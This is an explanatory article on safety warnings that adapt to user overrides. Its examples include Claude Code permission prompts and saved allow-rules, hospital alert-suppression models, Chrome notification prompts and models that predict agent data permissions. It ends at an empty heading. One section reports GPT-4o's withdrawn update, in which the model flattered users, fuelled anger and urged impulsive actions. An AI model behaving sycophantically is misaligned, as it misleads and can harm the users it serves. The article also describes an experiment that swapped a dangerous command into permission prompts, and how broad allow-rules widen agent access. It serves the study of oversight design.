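# Safety warnings that adapt to users' overrides, and the feedback loops this creates

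## How a warning learns from the people who dismiss it

An adaptive warning is a safety warning whose rules or thresholds change based on how people have responded to it. Such warnings appear in hospital prescribing software, in web browsers for website permissions, and in AI agents for actions that need a person's approval. A simple example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which an AI model writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer.

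In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most commands and shows the developer a prompt. When the agent is about to run a project's tests, the prompt displays the command, `npm test`, and several possible answers. One is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". Choosing it approves the command and saves a rule that allows any command beginning with `npm test`, because the asterisk stands for any text. Claude Code writes the rule to a settings file in the project's code repository and applies it in every later session there. After that, the agent runs the tests without showing a prompt.

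This is usually harmless, but the rule matches the text of a command, and `npm test` runs whatever test script the project currently defines. The script can change while the command stays the same, so the developer's one click also approves scripts written later.

According to Anthropic's documentation, sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor have started by default in "auto mode" instead of Manual mode since version 2.1.283. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the developer's place. Developers can still choose Manual mode, which shows the mechanism most clearly.

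### The loop

Going ahead despite a warning is called an override. Approving an action that an agent has stopped to ask about counts as one. An adaptive warning feeds overrides back into its own rules, and the path runs like this:

detector → warning → response → record → changed rule → next warning

1. A detector sorts actions into those that call for a warning and those that do not. It may be a list of rules, as in Manual mode, or a statistical model that gives each action a risk score and triggers a warning above some threshold.
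2. The warning appears on the screen.
3. The person heeds it or overrides it.
4. The software records the response. The record may be a saved rule, a row in a hospital's alert log or a browser's count of how often someone clicked "Block".
5. A user, an administrator or an automatic program changes the detector's rule on the strength of that record.
6. A similar action comes along, and the detector applies the changed rule. The warning appears as before, appears in a less conspicuous form, or does not appear.

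Suppression, in which a warning no longer appears in cases where it once did, changes what the loop can learn from then on. The system records users' responses to warnings, so it collects evidence only about the cases in which it warns. This is called one-sided feedback. If a suppressed warning would have been right, the damage may well be discovered somewhere, but the loop has no step that uses that discovery to update the rule.

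### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is a warning about a dangerous action, and a false alarm is a warning about a harmless one. A miss is a dangerous action that passes without a warning. The detector's hit rate is the share of dangerous actions that set off a warning, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that do.

The person at the screen sees neither rate. What that person can learn from experience is how often a warning, once it appears, turns out to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the probability that a displayed warning points to a real danger. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, give the formula:

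positive predictive value = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the detector catches 99% of dangerous actions and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. Over 100,000 actions the results are these:

| | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 99 (hits) | 4,995 (false alarms) | 5,094 |
| No warning | 1 (miss) | 94,905 | 94,906 |
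| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,094 warnings, 99 are true, so the positive predictive value is about 2%, or about fifty false warnings for every true one. A user who overrides every warning is right 98% of the time but lets through all 99 dangerous actions that the detector caught.

The detector in this example is good, but most of its warnings are false because danger is rare. If 1 action in 10 were dangerous, the same detector would have a positive predictive value of 69%. Raising the hit rate from 99% to 100% would add one true warning to the 5,094 and change almost nothing for the user. Only a lower false alarm rate would make the warnings much more reliable. Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate also limits what intrusion detection systems, which look for attackers in computer networks, can achieve. He thought the rate might have to fall to around 1 in 100,000,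 and that this was perhaps unattainable.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real dangers. Suppose an engineer raises the threshold of the detector in the table, so that it warns only about actions with a higher risk score. The false alarm rate might drop from 5% to 0.5%, and the hit rate from 99% to 80%. The number of warnings would then fall from 5,094 to about 580, of which 14% would be true, but the detector would miss 20 dangerous actions instead of one. An adaptive warning makes this tradeoff repeatedly, using people's responses to select which warnings to drop.

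The distinction between a hit and a false alarm is less clear in medicine. A hospital alert can be correct but uninformative, for example when it repeats what the doctor read about the same patient last month. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) treats such alerts as similar to false alarms. The number of false alarms counted in a hospital therefore depends on whether correct but uninformative alerts are included.

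### Four ways of adapting

The simplest way is for the user to add an exception, as in the `npm test` case. The user decides at step 5, and the change takes effect at once. A broader exception removes more protection. In Claude Code, a rule saved from a prompt covers only what the chosen answer named. If a developer approves two commands joined together, the program saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval. Some warnings and blocks are fixed rules, which overrides cannot change. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, no saved "allow" rule can approve a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the user's home directory.

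In hospitals an administrator often makes the change. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, describe this process at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. Staff rank the alerts that interrupt clinicians by how often clinicians override them, and compute each alert's override rate, the share of displayed alerts that users did not accept or acknowledge. A panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff then discusses why the hospital needed the alert and why people override it. The hospital can change what triggers the alert, how it appears or who receives it, or drop it altogether. The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* describes a programme led by nursing informatics staff that picked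 out alerts for "retirement or redesign". This process is slow, but it lets people ask what an override meant before they change the rule.

A model trained on past records can predict which warnings a person will dismiss, and the system then hides those warnings. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* describes models that predict physicians' responses to medication alerts at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, put such a model into daily use at a New York hospital system for reminders to offer patients the shingles vaccine. Each day the software retrains on the latest records and scores the next day's appointments by how likely the clinician is to act on the reminder. It hides the reminder for appointments that score below a cut-off, which the team set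 to remove about half of the reminders.

The shingles system differs from a danger warning in two ways. It shows a reminder, so "going ahead" means continuing the visit without giving the vaccine. And its model predicts whether the clinician will engage with the reminder at all, or order the vaccine. A clinician who opens it and records a reason to postpone counts as engaged. The feedback is still one-sided, since Chen and colleagues note that they cannot measure how clinicians would have responded to the hidden reminders.

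AI guardrails are checks outside or around an AI model that allow, block or query a request or action. Some learn in the remaining way, by storing a user's corrections and applying them to later requests. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 permission systems for AI agents and found several that turn a user's decision into lasting policy, including two that give the user no way to prevent or undo the change. Stored corrections can tighten or loosen a guardrail, because they include both refusals and approvals.

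### Whose responses count, and what silence does

Two systems that adapt in the same way can still protect people very differently, depending largely on whose responses set the rule. Pooled learning uses the combined responses of many users to set one rule for everyone, while personalised learning uses each user's own responses to set a separate rule for that user.

Google's Chrome browser has used both personal and pooled rules for the prompts in which websites ask to send notifications. Chromium Blog's *Introducing quieter permission UI for notifications* (2020) announced a less conspicuous prompt that would appear automatically for users who repeatedly refuse such requests and on sites whose requests very few people accept. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact thresholds. The pooled rule applied to sites in the bottom 5% by acceptance rate. The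 personal rule applied to anyone who refused three requests in a row within 28 days, on any sites, and from then on it quietened requests from every site that person visited.

Chrome later replaced the personal rule with a trained model that combines the two kinds of learning. The model learns general patterns from many users who agreed to share their data, then predicts each user's next answer from their recent ones. Chrome uses it only if the user has seen at least four full-size prompts in the past 28 days. Quiet prompts do not count, so a user whose prompts have nearly all gone quiet should eventually drop below four and start to see full-size prompts again. The shingles system also combines the two, training on all the clinicians' records together and using each clinician's own history in the score.

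What happens to the action when no warning appears matters just as much. After a user chooses "don't ask again" in Claude Code, the command runs without a prompt, which is silent allowing. A hospital that hides a drug alert also allows silently, because the prescription still goes through. Chrome uses silent refusing for notifications, since a site can't send them until the user grants permission, and a user who overlooks a quiet prompt hasn't granted it. Google's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* later announced that the browser would also withdraw permission from sites that send many notifications to users who rarely respond to them.

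In both products, silence repeats the answer that the person gave before. Chrome users who kept refusing go on refusing without having to click, and Claude Code users who approved a command go on approving it. The mistakes that follow are not alike. A wrong silent refusal costs the user something useful, and the user has a fair chance of noticing because something fails to work. A wrong silent approval lets a dangerous action through, and there may be nothing to notice until the harm is done. (Refusals can be dangerous too, if what the system blocks is an urgent medicine or a backup.)

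A designer can choose a system's default response separately from how it learns from users. Claude Code, for example, has a "dontAsk" mode for unattended automated runs, which refuses any action that would otherwise bring up a prompt. The "allow" rules saved from the developer's past approvals still apply in this mode.

### Three views on learning from overrides

People who design and study these systems disagree about whether warnings should adapt to overrides. Some argue that they should, because a warning that nearly everyone dismisses is probably a false alarm, and removing it leaves people more attention for the rest. Others argue that this removes protection, because people also dismiss warnings out of habit or haste. They add that a system that learns from those dismissals stops warning about real dangers and then collects no evidence of its mistake. A third view is that a user's approval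 should permit only the action at hand, and that the rules should change only on separate evidence about what is dangerous.

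## The case for tuning warnings to overrides

One reason to let warnings adapt is that many of them are wrong, as hospital alerts show. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* checked a medication alert system against patients' records and judged only 7.3% of its alerts clinically appropriate. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96% in the 23 studies covered by the review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

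Hospitals also keep adding alerts. At the New York hospital system with the shingles model, Chen and colleagues counted 13 active alerts that interrupted clinicians in 2012 and 107 in 2018. The shingles reminder appeared 34,531 times in December 2018, and clinicians ordered the vaccine in response 6.4% of the time. Supporters of tuning see most of the other reminders as harmful, because each useless reminder takes a little of someone's attention, and a clinician who has learned to click past useless alerts may click past a serious one too.

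### A warning that nobody heeds

Part of the argument holds even if users are often mistaken. A warning stops a harmful action only when someone heeds it. If a hospital shows N alerts of one type and clinicians override a share r of them, then

harmful actions stopped ≤ N × (1 − r)

Suppose the hospital shows 10,000 such alerts in a year and clinicians override 99% of them. The alerts then stop at most 100 harmful prescriptions, no matter how many of the 10,000 prescriptions were harmful.

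The true number is usually lower, because people also heed false alarms. It equals the number of alerts times the harm rate (the share of warned-about actions that would cause harm) times the catch rate (the share of those harmful actions that the user stops). With a harm rate of 2% and a catch rate of 5%, the 10,000 alerts concern 200 harmful prescriptions and stop 10 of them. The other 190 go through whether or not the alert appears. Hiding this type of alert would let through 10 more harmful prescriptions a year and spare clinicians 10,000 interruptions.

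Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the 10 cases are. But as the override rate approaches 100%, the number of cases in which hiding the alert could do harm approaches zero. This holds even if every override was a mistake, because a correct warning has no effect if everyone dismisses it.

### What the person at the screen knows

Supporters also argue that many overrides are justified because the user knows something the detector does not. According to *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, current medication alert systems do not use a patient's medication history. A doctor may prescribe a drug again knowing that the patient tolerates it, and still get the warning.

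Other overrides correct plain errors in the records. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined alerts in the intensive care units of an American teaching hospital. The system warned against giving potassium chloride in salt water to a patient with a recorded allergy to heparin, a blood thinner, because it had matched the salt water in the two entries. Someone had entered another patient's severe reaction to seafood as an iodine allergy, which set off a warning about the heart drug amiodarone. A doctor at the bedside can immediately see that such warnings are wrong.

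The user's knowledge matters even more with AI agents, because the right answer to some permission requests depends only on what the user wants. One person is happy for an assistant to read their calendar when it plans a trip, another is not, and neither is wrong. The case for learning from users' answers is strongest when a prompt protects only the user's own privacy, because the answer is what the system needs to learn.

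### Evidence in bulk

A hospital could in principle tune its alerts on evidence of harm, but such evidence is scarce, and someone has to establish in each case that an error took place. Records of how users respond to alerts are far more plentiful. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that used each kind of data. Lee and colleagues (2022) built a model to predict prescription errors in the children's department of a Korean university hospital, using data on 1,609 errors and 137,802 normal prescriptions. A model built to predict users' responses at an American university hospital used 3,481,634 alerts from a single year.

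Expert review, as used at the Mayo Clinic, is another alternative. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's Clickbusters programme, clinicians and alert specialists took alerts through a ten-step review. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) report in *Why do users override alerts?* that the programme cut unnecessary alerts by 15%. They describe manual review as clinically sound but laborious. Overrides come in every day without extra work, and they concern the alerts that people currently see.

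### How a suppression model is built

A suppression model uses this record to make a prediction for each new case. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* describes a simple example.

The researchers collected the prescriptions that set off an alert at the Taiwanese teaching hospital between August 2018 and May 2019, about 9,200 in total, or roughly 3% of all prescriptions. Many were duplicates for the same patient, diagnosis and drug, so they kept only the latest in each set, which left 6,453.

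The researchers then described each prescription by the patient's gender, the diagnosis, the drug, the physician and the department. This kind of model requires numerical input, so each diagnosis, drug, physician and department had its own column, which held 1 if it applied to the prescription and 0 if it did not. There were 822 columns for diagnoses, 262 for drugs, 227 for physicians and 29 for departments.

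The model was trained to predict whether the physician accepted or rejected the alert. The training labels did not record whether the prescription was dangerous.

The team trained five kinds of model on part of the data and tested them on a fifth they had set aside. A neural network did best, with an area under the curve of 0.94, which means it would score a randomly chosen accepted alert above a randomly chosen rejected one 94% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. The network predicted the physician's response correctly in 85% of cases according to the paper's abstract and in 88.5% according to its results table.

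The last step in the team's proposed design is to apply a cut-off to the model's prediction. An alert appears as usual if the model predicts that the physician will accept it. Otherwise, the system hides it or shows it without interrupting the physician. Each physician would also get a weekly email listing the alerts the system had recorded. The paper's discussion implies that it counts an accepted alert as a positive case. If so, at the cut-off used in the test, the model recognised 87% of the alerts that physicians accepted. Physicians would no longer see the other 13% in the normal way, although they were ready to heed them. The team tested the model only on past data, so the study did not measure any reduction in alerts or effect on patients.

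### The shingles model in daily use

For the shingles model, Chen and colleagues used 695,311 past reminders shown to 780 clinicians, whose response rates ranged from 0% to 92%. The team therefore gave the model each clinician's recent and long-term response rates, along with the clinician's role and specialty, the number of recent visits, and the patient's characteristics and history with the reminder.

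The model is a set of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The team split the data by clinician, so the test cases came from clinicians whose records were not used in training. The model's area under the curve was 0.919.

To choose the cut-off, the team ranked 12,980 past reminders by score. Clinicians had ignored 6,475 of the 6,490 reminders in the lower half, or 99.77%. If hiding a reminder does harm only when a clinician would have heeded it, hiding all 6,490 could have lost at most 15 useful responses. The team more cautiously estimated a 1% loss of vaccine orders, and on that basis hospital staff agreed to hide the lower half, except at patients' first primary care visits.

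In early 2019 the team switched the model on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. The weekly averages were these:

| | Model off | Model on |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders shown | 6,124 | 3,541 |
| Reminders that clinicians engaged with | 1,162 | 1,118 |
| Vaccine orders | 331 | 326 |
| Reminders per order | 18.5 | 10.9 |

With the model on, clinicians saw 42% fewer reminders but ordered almost as many vaccines. Orders fell by five a week, or about 1.5%, which is close to the predicted loss and well within chance variation. But the comparison covers only three weeks with the model and three without, and weekly orders varied a good deal while the model was on, so the team could easily have missed a real loss of 5%. The team did not measure patients' health, and it warned that clinicians might later get used to seeing fewer reminders and respond to them less.

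This evidence is still unusually direct for the field. Graafsma and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2023 for studies that used AI to improve hospital medication alerts, and found ten. Two of them, including the Taiwanese one, predicted users' responses. Hospitals had put the AI-based alerts into practice in only two of the ten studies, and no study had tested its model on data from another institution. The shingles pilot is not among the ten because it concerned a vaccination reminder.

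### Predicting permissions for AI agents

An AI agent that books a flight may need the user's name, date of birth, passport details and payment card, and may pass each to a different tool. If it asks permission to share every item, using it may be no easier than booking the flight directly. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns to answer these requests on the user's behalf.

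The researchers first surveyed about 200 Americans, who imagined that they were training a personal assistant and decided whether it could share particular pieces of data with particular tools. They could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share". For training and testing, the researchers kept only the "always" and "never" answers, since only these were meant as standing instructions. That left 7,563 decisions from 181 people, 5,244 to share and 2,319 to refuse.

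The model combines two ways of learning. One is collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's answers from those of similar people and is used in many film and shopping recommendations. Wu and colleagues set up a table with a row for each user and a column for each kind of request, most of it empty. A program assigns every user and every request a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until they fit the known answers. Users who have answered alike end up with similar lists. To fill an empty cell, the program multiplies the user's numbers by the request's numbers and adds up the results. A high total predicts "share" and a low one "refuse".

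In-context learning uses the person's own history. The researchers gave o3-mini, an OpenAI language model, a prompt describing the user's age group, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. The prompt also listed the user's earlier decisions, each with the task, the tool and the type of data. The model then predicted the user's answer to a new request and gave a confidence score. Unlike collaborative filtering, it could handle a new type of data without retraining.

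In the combined system, collaborative filtering runs first. Its most reliable predictions, covering 35% of requests, go into the prompt as further examples. When Wu and colleagues also added the less reliable predictions, the results got worse.

The combined model's predictions matched the user's decisions on 85.1% of all requests. When it acted only on predictions with at least 0.91 confidence, 94.4% matched, but those predictions covered just 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the other three quarters. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better on its own most confident predictions, which matched 95.8% of the time and covered 27.3% of requests.

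The model was much more accurate when it had a user's past decisions. Without them, it was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than a program that always shares, which would have been right 69.3% of the time because people agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 cases. Adding decisions from one to four past tasks raised the model's accuracy to 77.7%. It predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of users, but was right only 49% of the time for one person who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

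In all these figures, "accurate" means that the model gave the same answer as the user, whether or not that answer was safe. If a user would give a travel tool a passport number it does not need, an accurate model would share it too. Participants did make such mistakes. When the assistant asked for unnecessary data that participants thought was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. According to the paper, the model was tested only on requests for data that the task required, so the 94.4% does not show how the model would respond to a tool that asks for too much. The scenarios were also imaginary, so no one's data was at stake and the study could not measure harm.

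One kind of error is sharing data against the user's wishes. On the full set of requests, the model would have done this in 15.2% of the cases where the user refused. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest setting a stricter confidence threshold and asking the user about uncertain requests. They present the system as a proof of concept and say that a finished one would also need to let users revoke permissions and correct its mistakes.

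### Using the reasons people give

Many hospital systems let clinicians record why they are overriding an alert. Staff can use these reasons to work out how to fix the alert, which may be better than hiding it.

Liu and colleagues describe an alert that advised insulin for emergency patients. Doctors often overrode it and wrote that the patient was already on insulin. Their comments pointed to a fault in the alert's logic, which investigators found failed to count certain earlier doses. A model trained only on the overrides, without the comments, would have learned to hide the alert, even for patients who did need insulin. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier project that trained a program to pick out important comments and used them to find malfunctions in 26% of alert rules.

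Clinicians at Vanderbilt wrote 85,886 comments in a year, too many to read. Many are routine, such as "patient declined" or "out of season" on a reminder about flu vaccination. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and two physicians summarise the reasons given in 3,919 comments on eight alerts. Five specialists then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4's summaries and the physicians' both averaged 4.5 for accuracy, but GPT-4's scored higher for completeness, at 3.4 against 2.7. One physician had misread "ambulatory", which in these comments meant that the patient was up and walking, as a note about where the patient was.

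Summarising a year of comments with GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, would have cost about eight dollars at November 2023 prices. The specialists judged the summaries useful for improving alerts, but the study did not follow what happened to the alerts or to patients afterwards.

Some systems offer a menu of reasons instead of free text. One option in the intensive care units was "Inaccurate warning", and *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* tested whether it identified bad alerts. Clinicians chose it for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers examined the 93 that concerned allergies, doses or drug interactions, and agreed with the clinician in 61. They judged 40 of the 48 allergy overrides appropriate, but none of the 15 drug interaction overrides. The reliability of a stated reason can therefore depend on the type of alert.

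### What the view depends on

The case for tuning rests on several claims about people and about danger, which the prediction models take as given:

- People override mostly because a warning is wrong or useless, and seldom out of habit or haste. Chart reviews differ widely on this: in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the share of overrides that reviewers found appropriate ran from 29% to 100%. If many overrides are mistakes, a model trained on them may perpetuate poor decisions, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* points out.
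- An overridden warning has had no effect. A doctor may override an interaction alert and still watch the patient more closely because of it, and the log records this as a plain override.
- The override rate would stay high if the warning remained. A clearer or better-timed version of the same warning might persuade people to heed it, and then hiding it would cost more than the past record suggests.
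- Fewer warnings leave people more attentive to the ones that remain.
- New cases resemble old ones. A command, a drug or a website that was harmless a hundred times has to be about as harmless the next time, even after the warning has gone and the system has stopped collecting responses.
- The warnings that people rarely heed do not include a few that prevent disasters. A cut-off based on predicted responses counts a missed fatal overdose the same as a missed minor one.
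- When a system pools responses, one person's overrides are a fair guide to which warnings another person needs.

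## The case that tuning to overrides removes protection

Critics of tuning reject several of these assumptions. Their argument has four steps:

1. People override warnings out of haste and habit as well as judgement.
2. The software treats every override as a sign of a false alarm, and eventually stops showing the warning.
3. With the warning gone, the system collects no evidence that it was needed.
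4. Users take the silence as a sign that the action is safe, and check less carefully themselves.

Most critics rely on only one or two of these steps. Researchers who study how people approve AI agents' actions usually use steps 1 and 2 to argue that approvals are a poor record of what people want. Studies of broken hospital alerts support step 3, and experiments on how people use automated checks support step 4.

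### Haste and habit

In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) studied a new alert at a hospital in Singapore. It asked physicians whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, since long use can cause infection. The alert appeared every time a physician opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason to keep it. Over 20 months, 1,152 physicians saw it 66,049 times and dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts within three seconds. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds on a physician's first alert to 2.4 seconds on the sixtieth.

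To separate habit from other causes, Wang and colleagues gave each physician a "habit strength", which starts at 0 and changes after every alert:

new strength = old strength + α × (a − old strength)

The value of a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 if not, and α sets how fast habits form. With α at 0.1, one dismissal raises the strength to 0.1, a second to 0.19, and ten in a row to 0.65. The team then compared each physician's responses over time and found that the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher when habit strength was one standard deviation higher.

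This is weaker evidence of thoughtlessness than it looks, because habit strength is a running average of past dismissals and so also rises when a physician has good reason to keep dismissing. A physician who decided yesterday that a patient needs the catheter can sensibly close today's alert in a second. Wang and colleagues adjusted for how many alerts each physician had seen about each patient, but this only partly solves the problem.

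For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts.

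Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval. Even so, a system that learned from these approvals would have learned that dangerous commands were acceptable.

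### One label for every override

A person who overrides a warning may agree with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* lists the reasons clinicians chose for overriding an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. They overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, and in 650 of those overrides they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some may not have followed through. But they didn't call the alert false in any of those 650 cases, and a program that counts overrides would treat them all as false alarms.

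The reasons available for overriding drug interaction alerts are similarly mixed. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) found that many were commitments to a later step, such as lowering a dose or ordering a test. Some were that another person would handle the matter, and many others were that the alert was inaccurate.

Clinicians may disagree about whether removing an alert is safe, even when they want it gone. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) showed 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists the 24 drug interaction alerts that doctors at their hospital overrode most, and asked whether each could safely be turned off for everyone. No more than 13 of the 24 respondents agreed to turn off any one alert. A common reason for turning one off was that it was "well known". Someone who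 gives this reason already knows about a real danger, but turning the alert off would also remove the warning for colleagues who don't.

The same study also offers some support for tuning, because the more often doctors overrode an alert, the more people recommended turning it off. Override counts track clinicians' opinions, but they do not measure whether those opinions are safe to follow.

Salerno and colleagues rely on these first two steps when they warn against permission systems that learn from past decisions. They argue that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and should not by themselves count as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also cautions critics that an override does not prove fatigue or unsafe care. It advises hospitals to look at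 the reasons for overrides and at later safety results, not just the override rate.

### No evidence from silence

A missing warning can go unnoticed because, unlike a useless one, it doesn't generate complaints and overrides every day. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an example at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. An alert reminding doctors to monitor thyroid function in patients taking the heart drug amiodarone stopped working when someone changed the drug's internal code in another system. ThinkReliability, a consultancy that analysed the case, dates the failure to 2009 and its discovery to February 2013.

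A second alert at the hospital, for lead screening in children, stopped after someone accidentally edited its rule. Wright and colleagues say that when alerts fail to appear, the problem is "particularly difficult to detect". These failures were accidents, not the result of a program learning to hide alerts, but they show how long a large hospital can go without noticing that a useful warning has disappeared.

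Supporters of tuning assume that people will keep ignoring an alert they rarely heed, so hiding it loses little. While the alert is on the screen, staff can test that assumption by studying the overrides, and if they find that many of the prescriptions are dangerous, they can redesign the alert. Once they hide it and stop keeping records, they have no cases to study.

A hospital can avoid part of this problem by logging the alerts it hides and checking what happens to those patients. The objection therefore applies mainly to systems that learn only from users' responses. Whether such a system can recover from a mistake depends largely on whether it ever shows hidden warnings again. Formal models of one-sided feedback describe this dependence precisely.

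### Silence taken as safety

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested how people prescribe when software fails to warn them. They gave 120 medical students in Australia nine imaginary patients each, with a list of drugs to prescribe. One drug on every list was clearly dangerous for that patient. The software treated the patients in three ways, and the students missed the danger at very different rates:

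| What the software did | Dangerous drugs missed |
|---|---|
| Warned about the dangerous drug | 8.3% |
| Made no checks, and the students knew it | 49.1% |
| Gave no warning about the dangerous drug, and a false one about a safe drug | 77.8% |

The students did worse with software that missed the danger than with no automated checks, even though they had a drug reference and instructions to double-check the alerts. The false warning may have distracted them, which could explain part of the difference. The researchers had also told them that the alerts were highly accurate, whereas a doctor who has spent years clicking past bad alerts may trust the software less when it shows no alert.

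The earlier calculation of the harm from hiding an alert treats the number of harmful prescriptions as fixed. If doctors check less because they expect the software to warn them, that number could rise after a hospital hides an alert. Lyell and colleagues did not test this, but their result suggests that, as a precaution, a hospital should tell its doctors when the software stops warning them about a danger.

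The risk also depends on who silenced the warning. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" knows about the exception, at least for a while, but a doctor whose hospital uses a model to hide alerts may not know which ones are missing.

### Exceptions piling up in Claude Code

Users' own exceptions can be very broad, as in Claude Code. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed commands such as `npm test`) run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have "interpreter rules", such as one that allows every command beginning with `python`.

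An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. A command beginning with `python`, for example, can run any Python code, including code that deletes files or sends them to a stranger. Anthropic therefore considers rules that allow all of an interpreter's commands without a prompt practically equivalent to allowing everything. A developer might write such a rule just to stop the prompts about one harmless script.

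Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone with a rule has a very broad one. If they are shares of rule-writers, about a quarter of all users have a very broad rule. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. New users who write rules early could account for some of that growth, so it does not prove that individual users keep loosening their settings. It also does not show that the rules led to harm.

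The figures show the mechanism that worries critics. A saved rule stays in force until someone removes it, so an impatient click can last as long as a careful decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface", meaning the set of actions that run without a check. This criticism relies on steps 2 and 3, in which the software turns a click into a standing permission and the user then sees no prompt that might reveal a mistake. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) discusses a related point from Michael and Roesner's survey, that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation. Anthropic evidently shares some of the concern, since auto mode sets aside the broadest allow-rules.

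### When users' approval trained the model

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

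A made-up example shows how adding a reasonable signal can do this. Suppose an honest but unwelcome answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the scores are:

honest answer = 0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w = 0.9 − 0.5w

flattering answer = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest answer scores higher overall as long as w is below 0.375. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the primary signal alone still scores the honest answer higher. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

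Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the updated model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update. The user trial could hardly have corrected the training, because both largely measured whether people liked the answers. Suppression models face a similar difficulty when researchers judge them by how well they predict overrides.

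OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it promised to change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to expert testers, and letting some users opt in to trying models early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good.

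Unlike with an adaptive warning, users' approval in this episode trained the model itself, and nobody was dismissing a warning. The episode supports the claim that approval can be a poor guide to what is good for people, but it provides little evidence about step 3. The flattering answers stayed visible, which helps explain why OpenAI noticed the problem within days, while the thyroid alert in Boston was missing for years.

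### Warnings that people switch off

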